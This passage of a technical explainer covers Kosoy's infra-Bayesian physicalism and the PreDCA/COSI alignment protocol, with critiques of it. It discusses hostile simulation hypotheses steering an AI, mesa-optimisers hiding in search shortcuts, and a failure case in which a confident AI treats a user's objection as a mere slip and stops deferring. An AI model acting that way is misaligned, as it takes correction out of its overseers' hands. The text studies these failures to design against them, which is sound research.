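Any behaviour fits some utility function perfectly, namely the one that rewards exactly that behaviour. The AI therefore penalises complicated utility functions. It gives each candidate U a weight proportional to

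2^(g(G|U) − K(U)),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U.

Suppose a porter puts each of twenty parcels on either the top or the bottom shelf. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to do this, all equally likely under the baseline. The porter puts heavy parcels on the bottom and light ones on top, but misplaces one. The description lengths in the table are invented.

| Candidate goal | K | Policies that do at least as well | g | g − K |
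|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy parcels low, light ones high | 6 | 21 | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| Exactly these twenty placements | 22 | 1 | 20 | −2 |
| No preference | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0 | −1 |

The first goal gets about 3,100 times the weight of the second, although the second fits the porter's behaviour better. The AI can therefore attribute a goal to somebody who pursues it imperfectly. The highest value of g − K over all candidate goals also measures how agent-like a program is. A table is very good at staying exactly as it is, but a utility function that rewards this has to describe the whole table, so the table scores low on this measure.

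The baseline must be chosen carefully. One reader of the proposal pointed out that, with a uniform baseline, the AI might conclude that a person's only goal is to act exactly as that person's brain would. A policy specifies a response to every possible history, and even thirty yes-or-no observations have more than a billion possible sequences. If a program of a million bits gives a yes-or-no answer to each sequence, the goal of copying that program has a g of about a billion and a K of only about a million.

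A baseline that favours short programs prevents this. It gives the million-bit program's own policy a probability of at least about 2 to the power of minus a million, so g can't be much above a million and the copying goal scores roughly zero. A program can score much higher, and so count as an agent, by succeeding at a goal that is easy to state but hard to achieve. The rules of chess take few bits, but a program that plays well within a reasonable time takes many, so a strong player has a high g for a goal with a low K. The porter loses nearly all of its score because a six-bit sorting rule does the job just as well.

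According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Armstrong and Mindermann argued that nobody can infer a utility function from behaviour alone. The same actions could come from a competent planner with one goal or an incompetent planner with another, and a general preference for simple explanations doesn't settle which. Kosoy disagrees, because the formula gives credit only for goals that the program achieves unusually well, which rules out many of the perverse explanations. Kosoy accepts that the utility function is somewhat ambiguous when g is finite, as it is for any human, but suspects that an arbitrary or cautious choice among the candidates would be good enough.

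The score depends on more than outward behaviour. An agent's policy includes how it uses the computer the formalism gives it, so Kosoy sees the policy as covering something like the agent's conscious thoughts. The AI has to check that the universe also runs the calculations the agent supposedly relied on. Kosoy considers this check necessary but perhaps not sufficient, since a calculation could happen without its result reaching the agent.

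### Finding the precursors

An agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have followed some policy under which the AI's code would not run. Precursors include the technician who pressed the start button, a cat that could have bitten through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded Earth a century ago.

The definition prevents the AI from choosing whose values it serves. If the AI builds a new agent that is easy to please, that agent doesn't count as a precursor. The AI looks for precursors before it supposes any policy of its own, and at that stage the program of an agent that depends on the AI's actions isn't realised. The AI also gains nothing by changing its user's mind, because it infers the utility function from the user as they were before the AI existed.

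The definition is harder to apply with the liberal bridge transform, which never rules out that the AI's code is running somewhere. "Would not run" can then only mean that the code is no longer certain to run. With the conservative version from 2025, the phrase can have its literal meaning.

The problem that sent the robot over the cliff also arises here. If a hypothesis implies that the technician definitely presses the button, the AI can't meaningfully suppose that she doesn't, so it might overlook her, the most obvious precursor.

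Kosoy suggested "soft counterfactuals" as a remedy. The AI takes all the vaguer versions of the hypothesis that are not much more complex to describe, including some that leave the technician's choice open. It then supposes, across the whole group, that she doesn't press the button, and rescales the result so that its total mass is one again. Kosoy also thought that hypotheses certain enough to cause the problem might be too complicated to matter.

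A later idea defines causes by applying the bridge transform twice. After the first application, the AI keeps only the part of each manifest set that concerns some chosen programs, such as its own code. It treats this part as the physical state and applies the transform again. The second result shows which programs affect whether the chosen ones are realised. Kosoy considered two ways of cutting down the manifest sets and wasn't sure which was correct.

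### Picking out the user

The 2022 outline relied on a classifier to sort the precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant. The classifier would use each agent's intelligence score and computing resources, a rough model of humans from neuroscience, and whatever people knew about other AIs. Humans would count as benign, and the cat and the aliens as irrelevant. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier because it needed knowledge from outside computer science.

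Kosoy soon added a way to identify the user, so that the AI wouldn't have to serve everyone who ever lived. The user is the precursor that can affect the AI and be affected by it in the shortest round trip. To test one direction, the AI supposes that it takes a random action and calculates how much information about that action reaches the other agent's observations. The reverse calculation shows how quickly the other agent's actions reach the AI. Somebody at the keyboard can see the AI's output and reply within seconds, while a colleague who gets a printout by post needs days and an alien a hundred light years away needs at least two hundred years.

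By November 2022, Kosoy no longer thought that the protocol needed a model of human cognition or a separate step to filter out hostile hypotheses. Every agent within a fixed causal distance would count as a user, and the AI would discard any hypothesis with no user or more than one. The 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and hypothesised that it would reliably learn the user's values and act on them. The AI would go beyond imitation by pursuing the user's goals more capably than the user can.

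The main change from the first version to the second was how the AI recognises whom to serve. In the first, it had to know roughly what a human is, while in the second it looks for an agent that existed before the AI and stands in a close causal loop with it.

### Hostile simulation hypotheses

An AI that favours simple hypotheses might come to believe that it is inside a simulation. In this hypothesis, a civilisation in another universe reproduces everything the AI observes in order to influence what the real AI does. Even if the simulators don't exist, an AI that gives the hypothesis enough weight will act as they would want, perhaps at a moment when the simulation departs from ordinary physics.

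A Cartesian agent is especially vulnerable because of its bridge rule. Suppose the laws of physics take 2,000 bits and the rule that translates them into the AI's camera pixels takes another 10,000. The true hypothesis is then 12,000 bits long. The rival hypothesis also has laws of 2,000 bits, but its simulators compute the pixels themselves and write them somewhere conspicuous. Its bridge rule only has to specify where to read them, which might take 4,000 bits. The rival is 6,000 bits shorter, so the agent initially gives it 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the true hypothesis.

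Kosoy discussed this link between bridge rules and malign priors with Filan. IBP removes both the 10,000 bits and the 4,000, because the AI finds itself by searching each universe for its own code. The comparison then depends on how simple each universe is and how likely it is to run the AI on what the AI has observed. This removes the simulators' 6,000-bit advantage, but the rival hypothesis could still get more weight if the simulators' universe has shorter laws than ours.

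The remaining threat is especially serious for PreDCA. In a simulation hypothesis, the simulator could have chosen not to run the simulation, so it is a precursor of the AI. An AI that serves its precursors might then serve the simulator. The classifier was meant to catch such cases.

Kosoy later hoped to do without the classifier by proving an agreement theorem. Under Aumann's theorem, two people who start from the same prior and know each other's current probabilities can't agree to disagree. Kosoy conjectures something similar for two IBP agents that live in the same universe, have compatible priors, see what the other sees, and occupy no privileged place. A Cartesian AI that will soon be powerful has reason to think that simulators would target it, while its user has no reason to expect to be targeted, so the two could reach quite different beliefs about the same world. Under physicalism,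 neither viewpoint affects the weight of a hypothesis, and a simulation detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely would also have to contain the user.

If the conjecture is true, the AI will settle on hypotheses that the baker ought to believe too, and in all of them the baker will be the user. But the theorem might also require the two agents to have similar utility functions. In that case, it would guarantee that the AI ends up with the baker's values only if the AI already has them. Kosoy has acknowledged that this could make the result "a useless tautology", though the circularity may resolve favourably.

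Kosoy wants the same defence to cover goals that arise by accident during training. A learning system might develop an internal part, called a mesa-optimiser, that pursues its own goals. In Kosoy's design, the AI learns only hypotheses and calculates its policy from them. A mesa-optimiser would therefore have to be part of a hypothesis, where it would look like a hostile simulator. Kosoy concedes that many current systems don't separate learning from control so cleanly.

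A reader objected that a practical AI can't check every hypothesis, so a mesa-optimiser could hide in the shortcuts it uses to search for good ones. Kosoy answered that the AI would use an algorithm for which there is a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the correct hypothesis. This answer depends on an algorithm that nobody has yet found.

### Soto's critique

Martín Soto raised several objections in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (2022), and Kosoy replied to many of them in the discussion that followed.

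The first is that the bridge transform doesn't identify which programs are running. Suppose one program searches for a model of a formal system, which would show that the system is consistent, and another searches for a contradiction in it. If one succeeds, the other can't. A universe that runs only one of them therefore still contains information about the output of both, so both count as realised. Soto thinks that we care about which programs actually run, and that the flaw is too deep in the framework to fix quickly.

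Soto then gave a more disturbing version of the objection. The second program simulates a room with a person in it, gives the person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction, and outputs whether the person screamed. Its output is the opposite of the first program's, so a computer that only searches for models seems to realise a scream. Kosoy replied that a room with a person in it also realises many other computations, including everything the person says and does. The model search realises only the single bit, and the AI would not infer from that bit that a person exists.

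The reply works well for finding people, because a person's program has far too many outputs for another program to match by accident. But it doesn't restore the ordinary meaning of "running", since a complete enough table of someone's responses could still count as the person.

Soto also objected to the monotonicity principle and to the fact that IBP doesn't count copies, and expected that neither could change without a theoretical breakthrough. The conservative transform has since removed the need for the monotonicity principle without rebuilding the framework, though it loses two useful propositions. The objection about copies stands, because users will still care how many copies there are even if Kosoy is right that the number is meaningless. An AI that can express their values only in terms of manifest sets has to replace this concern with something else, and Soto worries that this could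 distort the values it infers.

On user detection, Soto suggested that a simulator could respond to the AI even faster than the human does by making microscopic changes to the simulated world. Kosoy's answer relies on the threshold for counting as a user. Suppose it is one second, the human's round trip takes 0.3 seconds, and the simulator's takes 0.1. Both count as users, and the AI discards hypotheses with two users. To avoid this, the simulator would also have to slow the human's round trip to more than one second. But the AI can observe the human responding to it, so a simulation that didn't reproduce those responses on time would contradict the evidence.

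Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't observe everything, so the simulator might slow down signals in parts of the brain that the AI can't see. Kosoy replied that a small delay would leave the human inside the threshold, and raised a more worrying case. A simulator might include only a rough version of the human, good enough to fool the AI but too crude to count as an agent. The AI would then identify the simulator as its only user. Kosoy suggested that the definition might need to cover rough versions of agents, or that any version good enough to fool the AI might turn out to be an agent with similar goals. Neither suggestion has been proved.

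Soto's main worry was that the AI has to search an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one. This range may be as large as the space of possible programs for the AI itself, which is where the alignment problem began. Soto saw no reason why weeding out hostile hypotheses should be easier than weeding out hostile programs, and doubted that a model of human cognition would help, because a simulator can resemble a human as closely as it needs to. Kosoy, who had by then dropped the model of human cognition, replied that cryptographers also face a vast range of possible attacks, yet have protocols that resist all of them if certain assumptions hold.

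Soto accepted that a great variety of attacks doesn't make a defence impossible. But a cryptographer can say exactly what it means to break a code before proving that nobody can do it. The protocol lacks an equivalent statement, which would need settled definitions of "precursor" and "user". The first weakness Kosoy named in the protocol was possible holes in the definition of precursors.

Soto's last objections concern the values themselves. People have many systematic biases, and the AI might be unable to distinguish these biases from what people really want. The usual hope is that a simple utility function will capture the values and leave out the biases, because biases are messy. The porter example supports this hope because the porter slips only once, but a consistent bias would not support it.

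Suppose the porter also handles red parcels and puts all of them on top, including five heavy ones, because red labels meant "light" in an earlier job. Under the goal "heavy low, light high", these five placements are the porter's only mistakes. There are 21,700 policies with at most five mistakes, so g is 5.6 and, with K at 6 bits, g − K is −0.4. Adding "but red always on top" to the goal might take four more bits. Under this longer goal the porter makes no mistakes, so g is 20 and g − K is 10. The AI gives the second goal about 1,400 times as much weight as the first, so it will keep stacking heavy red parcels on the top shelf. It could instead suppose that the porter had a false belief about red labels, but then it needs a rule for choosing between odd goals and odd beliefs, which is the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

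Soto feared that mistakes of this kind would affect the future permanently, since the AI would keep optimising for the values of particular people at a particular time. Kosoy didn't consider such lock-in a meaningful concern. As Soto understood the answer, people can only want what they want now, and this may include a wish to let later generations change their minds. The AI would respect that wish if it inferred it correctly.

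A mistake about the users' values is more serious because of a weakness Kosoy lists. Once the AI is confident it has identified its users and their utility function, it will defer to them only as far as that utility function requires. If the porter objects to the heavy red parcels, the AI may treat the objection as another slip. Kosoy hopes that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would let people notice the error before the AI becomes that confident.

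### People as unknown programs

An IBP agent can put itself on the list R of programs because it knows its own source code. Nobody knows a person's source code, so the agent would have to search through candidate programs and keep those that match what the person does.

Infinitely many programs match any finite record of behaviour, and they differ in what they would do in new situations. Under PreDCA, the AI would choose the most agent-like candidate, meaning the one with the highest g − K. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it tends to favour programs with simpler goals than the real person has. For example, if two programs account equally well for everything a woman has done, but one would sacrifice her friendships for her career in a situation she has never faced, the AI might choose that one because its goal is simpler.

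A brain is also noisy, so perhaps no program matches it exactly. Suppose a candidate program makes a hundred yes-or-no decisions, and for each one the person independently does what the program outputs with probability 0.99. The total variation distance for a single decision is 0.98, so the transform guarantees at least 0.98 of the mass on "realised". For all hundred decisions together, it guarantees no more than 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The remaining 0.87 can lie on manifest sets in which at least one decision isn't realised.

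A human life contains far more than a hundred decisions, so a program that fits a person very well may still count as almost certainly not running from beginning to end. The designers could add the noise to the program as an extra input, but then the AI needs a hypothesis about the noise in that brain. They could instead accept approximate matches, but that requires the same theory of rough agents that Kosoy wanted for the crude simulations. A looser test would recognise more real people, but it would also be easier for impostors to pass.

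### QACI and computational superimitation

Tamsin Leake's QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) locates a human through a piece of data instead. A person receives a file, the "question", and saves another file, the "answer", a fixed time later, perhaps a day. The question is long and distinctive enough for the AI to search its hypotheses for where it occurs. The AI then works out what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question. Answers can be used as new questions, so a counterfactual version of the person can think for much longer than a day before stating the goal that the AI should pursue. QACI therefore needs no definition of an agent and doesn't infer values from behaviour. But it needs a rule for recognising a file in a description of physics, which is close to the kind of bridge rule that Kosoy set out to remove. A simulator could also plant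 a copy of the file.

By 2026, Kosoy's protocol was called computational superimitation (COSI). A critic of plans to build superintelligent AI from a mathematical specification wrote that COSI rests on assumptions that "very few people understand well enough to question". The critic hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that they had specified alignment properly and then try to build such a system.

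Kosoy replied personally and on behalf of CORAL, Kosoy's research group, but said Appel might see the matter differently. Kosoy confirmed that they hope to build a superintelligent AI on COSI or something that develops from it, but only once the theory is "much, much more developed" and they have tested its assumptions extensively, partly by reducing them to a simple and intuitive core.

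## Whether the answer is a fact or an echo of the hypothesis

An AI can find people by looking for the programs they run only if a universe in fact runs some programs and not others. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. If they are right, a rock also runs whatever program a brain runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this view unlimited pancomputationalism, and notes that it would make the theory that thinking is computation nearly empty.

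### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's construction and answers it. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation keeps changing it, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can call the groups of states it passes through in each of the seven minutes s₁ to s₇, and define a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the machine requires. The same method works for any other sequence.

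Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only one run of the machine. A machine's rule determines what follows each state, however the machine got there, including states that a particular run never visits. If D also follows C under the rule, the rock needs a state that counts as C and would lead to one that counts as D. Putnam's construction doesn't supply such a state, or show that the rock would have kept to its sequence in slightly different surroundings. Chalmers doesn't rely on the complaint that a and b are artificial, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

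Chalmers then gets around his own objection by supposing that the object has a clock, which steps through its states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays where somebody sets it. Each dial setting gives a new sequence of states, which can be matched to states of the automaton that the actual run missed. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore runs every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too trivial to describe a mind.

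Automata with inputs are harder to match, because the object must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it never received. But an object that records all its inputs can still match them. For example, suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number, and another tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as running the second machine's program.

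Chalmers divides the program's state into components and requires a separate physical region for each. Some false cases still meet this requirement, but in these every component has to store the previous state of all the others. With three components, the system triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers is satisfied that no such system could exist in practice, but leaves open which further condition would exclude it in principle.

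Some philosophers doubt that unvisited states should matter at all. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied to Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system goes through the states of one particular run of a program. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection in an idle part of a conscious system makes some statements about what the system would have done false, but it is hard to believe that its experience changes.

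### What the bridge transform requires

The bridge transform compares the physical distributions that go with different outputs, so it doesn't need a mapping from physical states to symbols. Renaming the physical states leaves the comparison unchanged. A calculator that shows its answers in an unknown script realises the same products as an ordinary one. Putnam's construction only renames physical states, so it has no effect here. Calling the rock's state "63" doesn't change the fact that the rock would still be in that state if 7×9 were 42.

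Chalmers and IBP also use different kinds of counterfactuals. Chalmers asks what a system would do in another state or with another input, which we could in principle find out by pressing other keys. IBP asks what the world would be like if the same program gave a different output on the same input, for example if 7×9 equaled 42. No experiment can create that situation, because mathematics fixes the program's output for each input.

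Unused parts therefore matter less in IBP than on Chalmers's account. If a technician cuts every circuit that a calculator doesn't need for 7×9, Chalmers's account implies that it no longer runs a general multiplication program. In IBP, it still realises 7×9, provided that the display would have shown a different number if the product had been different. This partly agrees with Maudlin's intuition that inactive parts shouldn't matter.

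IBP also distinguishes the two machines that always output 0. Suppose somebody enters 91 into each, and R contains a program that checks whether 91 is prime. The laborious machine realises the check because its internal states would have been different if 91 were prime, even though its output would still have been 0. The other machine doesn't realise the check, because it records only that somebody entered 91, which would be true either way. The ever-growing systems fail to realise computations for the same reason, since they store everything needed to derive the answer but not the answer itself. All these results assume a hypothesis that describes the machines correctly.

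### A rock and a calculator

This example uses the program that outputs 7×9 and treats 42 and 63 as the only possible outputs. The rock can be warm or cool, and the calculator can show 42 or 63. The table gives two hypotheses for each object. All four have the form Θ = ⊤Γ ⋉ ϕ and differ only in the rule ϕ.

| Hypothesis | Physics if the output is 63 | Physics if the output is 42 | Greatest mass on "not realised" |
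|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rock | warm | warm | 1 |
| Linked rock | warm | cool | 0 |
| Working calculator | shows 63 | shows 42 | 0 |
| Stuck calculator | shows 63 | shows 63 | 1 |

The product is 63, so the first column of physics describes what actually happens. In that column, both rock hypotheses predict a warm rock and both calculator hypotheses predict a display of 63, so the verdict depends on the next column, which describes something that never happens. The transform can't distinguish the absurd linked-rock hypothesis from the working-calculator hypothesis, because they differ only in the names of the physical states.

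Putnam needed a contrived mapping to interpret a rock as performing multiplication, and a user of infra-Bayesian physicalism can do the same with a contrived ϕ. This is the basis for the charge that the hypothesis already contains the answer.

The charge that the answer restates the hypothesis is partly fair, though the transform does more than that. Few people would guess from the probabilities of a green light that a program can be unrealised at most 70% of the time, or that a fair-coin belief makes a program count as running. But these conclusions are only as good as the belief about how physics depends on arithmetic, which needs its own justification.

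### Whether a simplicity prior can exclude contrived links

Kosoy's answer to Filan implies that nobody should pick Θ by hand, because a simplicity prior and the agent's observations select among the possible links.

The linked-rock hypothesis needs an extra clause that picks out one rock from everything in the universe and ties its temperature to one program. If the clause takes 40 bits, the hypothesis starts with about a trillionth of the weight of the plain-rock hypothesis. A hypothesis with a working calculator needs no clause for the calculator if its behaviour follows from laws that also cover every other circuit.

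Pressing 3×4 and seeing 12 refutes the hypothesis that the calculator is stuck and always shows 63. Anyone who still defends that hypothesis has to add an exception for each further product, while "the display shows the product" covers them all. The counterfactuals we can test, about other keys, therefore provide evidence for the one we can't.

Some philosophers of computing also appeal to simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Millhouse's (2019) proposal to favour mappings that let a short program derive the computational description from the physical one. Measuring the program's length in bits gives a graded version of the distinction Chalmers couldn't find between natural and unnatural states. But the length depends on the language we write the descriptions in. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, and that number could easily be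 more than 40.

The penalty for a contrived link is also smaller than it first appears. Suppose a rock has 100 marks, each light or dark, and somebody claims that they display the outputs of 100 yes-or-no programs. If dark means yes, about half the marks will be wrong. The claimant can fix this with a list of which marks to read in reverse, which takes 100 bits. But a hypothesis without the link also needs 100 bits to describe the marks, because they follow no pattern. The list of reversals replaces that description, so the link lengthens the hypothesis only by the clause that names the programs, however many outputs the rock supposedly displays.

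That clause is short when the programs answer a list of questions such as "is n prime, for n from 1 to 100". It is very long when the programs compute a person's responses, because it then has to contain the person's program. A simplicity prior therefore protects better against wrongly concluding that a rock runs a mind than against wrongly concluding that it does arithmetic.

The prior must also give enough weight to genuine links, which is difficult. Under one hypothesis about the calculator, the display shows whatever the product is in the computational universe. Under a rival hypothesis, the physical laws include the multiplication, so the display shows 63 in every computational universe. The two hypotheses are nearly the same length and predict the same display for every key press. But under the rival, the calculator is no more connected to the product than a sticker is.

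The rival hypothesis does little harm if it treats all devices alike, because no policy then affects whether the product is realised, and the hypothesis has no influence on what the agent does. A mixed hypothesis, which looked up the responses of brains but worked out those of computers, could do harm, because an agent that took it seriously would neglect people who run on silicon. A suitable prior would therefore have to penalise contrived links and mixtures of this kind heavily, and genuine links only lightly. Penalising hypotheses for computing time as well as length might help, since looking up an answer is quicker than working it out, but nobody has yet written down a prior with these properties.

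### What the physical states contribute

The reader who asked why the agent doesn't start with beliefs about outputs made a related complaint. To that reader, the most important part of the construction seemed to be the rule for which pairs (y, α) are consistent with a policy. That rule doesn't involve Φ, so the reader wondered what the physical states added.

Besides pointing to the prior weights, Kosoy conceded that the framework might work without Φ. This version would apply a simplicity prior directly to beliefs about pairs (y, α) and admit only beliefs that the bridge transform leaves unchanged. But Kosoy added that finding the right prior for general intelligence is a big open problem, and that the solution may need Φ.

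Without Φ, the answer really is an echo of the hypothesis. The plain rock and the stuck calculator become the same hypothesis, in which the manifest set can be {42, 63}. The linked rock and the working calculator also become the same hypothesis, in which the manifest set contains only the correct product. Each hypothesis now specifies outright what has to be realised, and the transform only checks that the hypothesis is coherent, for example that it doesn't fix the product while leaving the product unrealised.

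Φ provides a language in which genuine links have short descriptions. The laws that govern circuits take few bits to write in terms of physics, while a bare list of every product anyone has ever computed would be long and have no obvious pattern. If physics helps determine which programs run, it does so mainly through the prior.

### Facts that the agent already knows

Kosoy and Appel raised a version of this worry. The support bound implies that any fact a hypothesis includes holds throughout every manifest set. Suppose an agent has worked out that 91 is 7×13, and its hypotheses therefore exclude every computational universe in which 91 is prime. The check on 91 then counts as realised in every universe the agent considers, even one that contains only a drifting rock. Kosoy has said that, roughly speaking, the answer to whether the universe is running 2+2 is always yes. Since a hypothesis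 represents what an agent knows, the programs a universe runs seem to depend on the agent's knowledge.

Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned a fact, the fact is physically recorded in the agent and really is manifest. A second agent can agree that the fact is manifest without knowing the fact itself, provided it knows that the first is a rational physicalist who will learn it. Kosoy and Appel conclude that there is "possibly" a sense in which manifest facts are objective.

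Suppose Ana multiplies 7 by 9 and writes the result in a notebook. Ben knows what she did but doesn't know the product. Ana's hypothesis allows only 63, so she counts the product as realised because there is no other output to compare it with. Ben's hypothesis allows both 42 and 63, and he also counts the product as realised, because a different product would have put a different number in the notebook. It doesn't matter whether Ana did the multiplication yesterday or will do it next year, because a physical state covers the whole history of the universe.

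The answer works less well for a universe that doesn't contain Ana, such as the one with the drifting rock. Nothing there records the product, but it still counts as realised under her hypothesis about that universe. This has a limited effect in practice, because an IBP agent can more or less ignore universes in which nothing depends on its code.

A lucky guess is a harder case. Suppose a programmer guesses that some enormous number is prime, builds the guess into an agent's hypotheses, and happens to be right. The agent's memory now contains a true statement, but it would contain the same statement if the number were not prime, so it counts as a sticker under the test that separates calculators from stickers. The formalism nevertheless treats the number's primality as realised, as it would if the agent had done the calculation. Ben would disagree if he knew where the guess came from. Kosoy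 and Appel's answer therefore works only for facts that reached the agent through a process that depends on them, and Θ does not show which facts those are.

The user can avoid the problem by leaving the computation's output unspecified in the hypothesis, even when they know what it is. To test whether a rock multiplies, for example, they can describe the rock as someone who didn't know the product would. The verdict then still depends on the user's beliefs about rocks, but no longer on their knowledge of arithmetic.

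The verdict depends more on who is asking under the conservative version of the transform than under the liberal version. Suppose Cara doesn't know the product or anything about Ana, and her description of the world contains nothing that depends on the product. Under the liberal version, Cara's answer leaves open whether the product is realised, so it is compatible with Ana's. Under the conservative version, Cara is certain that the product is not realised, while Ana is certain that it is.

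### Agreement between agents

Kosoy and Appel suggested studying objectivity through agreement theorems. Kosoy later hoped the same kind of result would protect an AI from hostile simulation hypotheses. Aumann's agreement theorem requires agents to share a prior. Kosoy told Filan that two Cartesian agents in some sense lack a shared prior, because each states its prior from its own point of view, but that physicalist agents could have one.

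They would also have a common subject to agree about, namely which programs are running and what they output. Kosoy connected this to the problem of getting an AI to honestly report what it knows. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had asked what would count as an honest answer if the AI's beliefs are only about its own point of view. Kosoy thinks facts about computations could be the shared truth such an answer needs.

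Kosoy and Appel consider the case of a user and an AI the most important. If the two disagree about which computations are realised, they can try to bring about different things even with the same loss function. Ben agreed with Ana only because he knew about her notebook, so an agreement theorem would have to specify how much each party needs to know about the other.

Such a theorem would show that the verdict doesn't depend on which agent asks, but the verdict would still depend on the prior. Suppose Ana's prior makes the plain rock a thousand times as likely as the linked rock, while Ben's makes them equally likely. Both hypotheses predict a warm rock, and the product is always 63, so studying the rock will never resolve their disagreement about whether it multiplies.

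## From toy universes to the actual one

The worked examples so far use few enough programs and physical states to fit in a table. An agent in our universe would need a description of quantum physics, a way to carry out the transform for far more programs, a prior over its hypotheses and some guarantee that it can learn. Of these, IBP has made the most progress on quantum physics.

### Quantum physics

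A classical physical state gives every particle a position and a velocity. Quantum mechanics instead gives the probabilities of the results of any single measurement, but for many pairs of measurements, such as position and momentum, it gives no joint probabilities. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses Knightian uncertainty in place of the missing joint probabilities. In that paper, a physical state lists one result for every possible measurement of the universe, whether or not anyone makes it. For each policy of the agent, the Born rule fixes the probabilities for each measurement separately, and the hypothesis leaves the joint probabilities open.

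Even a single particle allows infinitely many measurements, so the article takes a finite set of them, applies the liberal bridge transform and drops the physical states. A larger set makes the description finer, which can only narrow the resulting belief. The final belief consists of whatever the results for all finite sets have in common.

In the article's smallest example, an agent reads a qubit, a quantum system with two possible readings, 0 and 1, which are equally likely here. The agent then presses a left or a right button, and its memory records the reading and the press. The agent has four possible policies, such as LR, which means pressing left after a 0 and right after a 1.

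Suppose the agent follows LL and the description covers only the contents of the memory. If the memory holds "0, left", the description is compatible with both LL and LR. The agent's response to 0 is realised, but its response to 1 need not be. This matches the Copenhagen interpretation, the textbook view that a measurement collapses the system to a single outcome.

The article assumes no collapse. The qubit and the memory end up in a joint superposition of "read 0, pressed left" and "read 1, pressed left". We can add a measurement that checks whether they are in exactly this superposition:

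| Result | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

Under LL the result is always yes. Remapping everything to LR shows that manifest sets containing LR can have at most 1/4 of the mass. The limit is also 1/4 for RL, and 0 for RR. So manifest sets that contain any policy besides LL can have at most half the mass in total. The rest lies on {LL}, where both responses are realised, so with probability at least 1/2 the universe runs two copies of the agent, one that read 0 and one that read 1.

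Further measurements raise the guarantee. Once the description includes all of them, the universe runs each copy with probability at least 0.87, although the Born rule gives each reading a probability of only 0.5. The article's main theorem shows that if an event has Born probability p, the guaranteed probability that the universe runs a copy of the agent that observes it lies between p and √(p(2 − p)). The guarantee therefore stays low for very unlikely observations. It is at most 0.14 for a Born probability of 0.01, and at most 0.014 for 0.0001. Kosoy, who contributed several of the core ideas, concludes that any statistical test a copy runs will confirm the Born rule in the long run, provided that the branches don't interfere with each other.

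On the many-worlds view, every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so its defenders have to explain what it means for one branch to be more probable than another. In IBP, several branches can be realised together, but not all of them have to be, and a set of branches has a definite guaranteed probability. But IBP takes the Born rule as an input, whereas some defenders of many worlds try to derive it. Branches can also seem to disappear in IBP, because the guaranteed probability of a history up to noon can be higher than that of all its continuations taken together.

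The difference from Copenhagen matters to a selfish agent whose later losses all depend on one reading. Suppose a reading of 0 means a loss of 0 at every later step and a reading of 1 means a loss of 1. The expected loss per step is 0.5 under Copenhagen but about 0.13 under IBP, because the 2021 loss function counts the best-off copy. The article proves that the lowest achievable average losses under the two views converge if the agent can always get from any situation to any other.

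The views also differ in the Wigner's friend thought experiment. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. If the friend believes the first measurement caused a collapse, they can expect Wigner's two results to be equally likely even though Wigner is certain of one of them. When the friend's loss depends on what Wigner sees, the two beliefs lead to different policies. An IBP agent in the friend's place chooses the policy that is best without a collapse.

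These results come from a toy model that still separates the agent from its environment. Its only programs are the agent's own responses, and it stipulates that physics depends on them. A realistic version would include programs that calculate the predictions of quantum field theory digit by digit, and the agent would have to arise from the laws of physics. The article calls an account of how the agent arises a "theory of origin", and nobody has formalised one. Kosoy adds that the results need rechecking for the conservative version. That may not be routine, since the construction relies on finer descriptions narrowing the answer, and the conservative version lacks this property.

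### The cost of the calculation

Ten yes-or-no programs give 1,024 computational universes and 2¹⁰²⁴ manifest sets, a number with 309 digits. The definition also tests a candidate against every remapping, of which there are 1,024¹⁰²⁴, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The earlier agent that acts three times needs 21 programs for its own code alone, and its number of manifest sets has more than 600,000 digits.

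For a hypothesis that combines total ignorance with a rule ϕ, finding the worst expected loss means solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. But this one has a variable for every triple of a computational universe, a manifest set and a physical state, which is too many to write down even for ten programs.

In an important special case, each physical state has the same probability under every computational universe that allows it. The memory in the qubit example meets this condition, since "0, left" has probability 1/2 under LL and LR and is impossible under RL and RR. The indicator light doesn't, because green has probability 0.7 after one output and 0.4 after the other. When the condition holds, a result from the 2021 post gives the transform explicitly. If the loss function also obeys the monotonicity principle, the user needs to consider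 only one manifest set for each physical state, the set of all computational universes that allow it. With ten programs, that means checking 1,024 universes per state instead of searching through 2¹⁰²⁴ sets.

A user can also keep R short by leaving out computations that don't matter to the question. This helps less with an agent, which has to include its own code in R. No published method appears to approximate the transform in general with a known margin of error.

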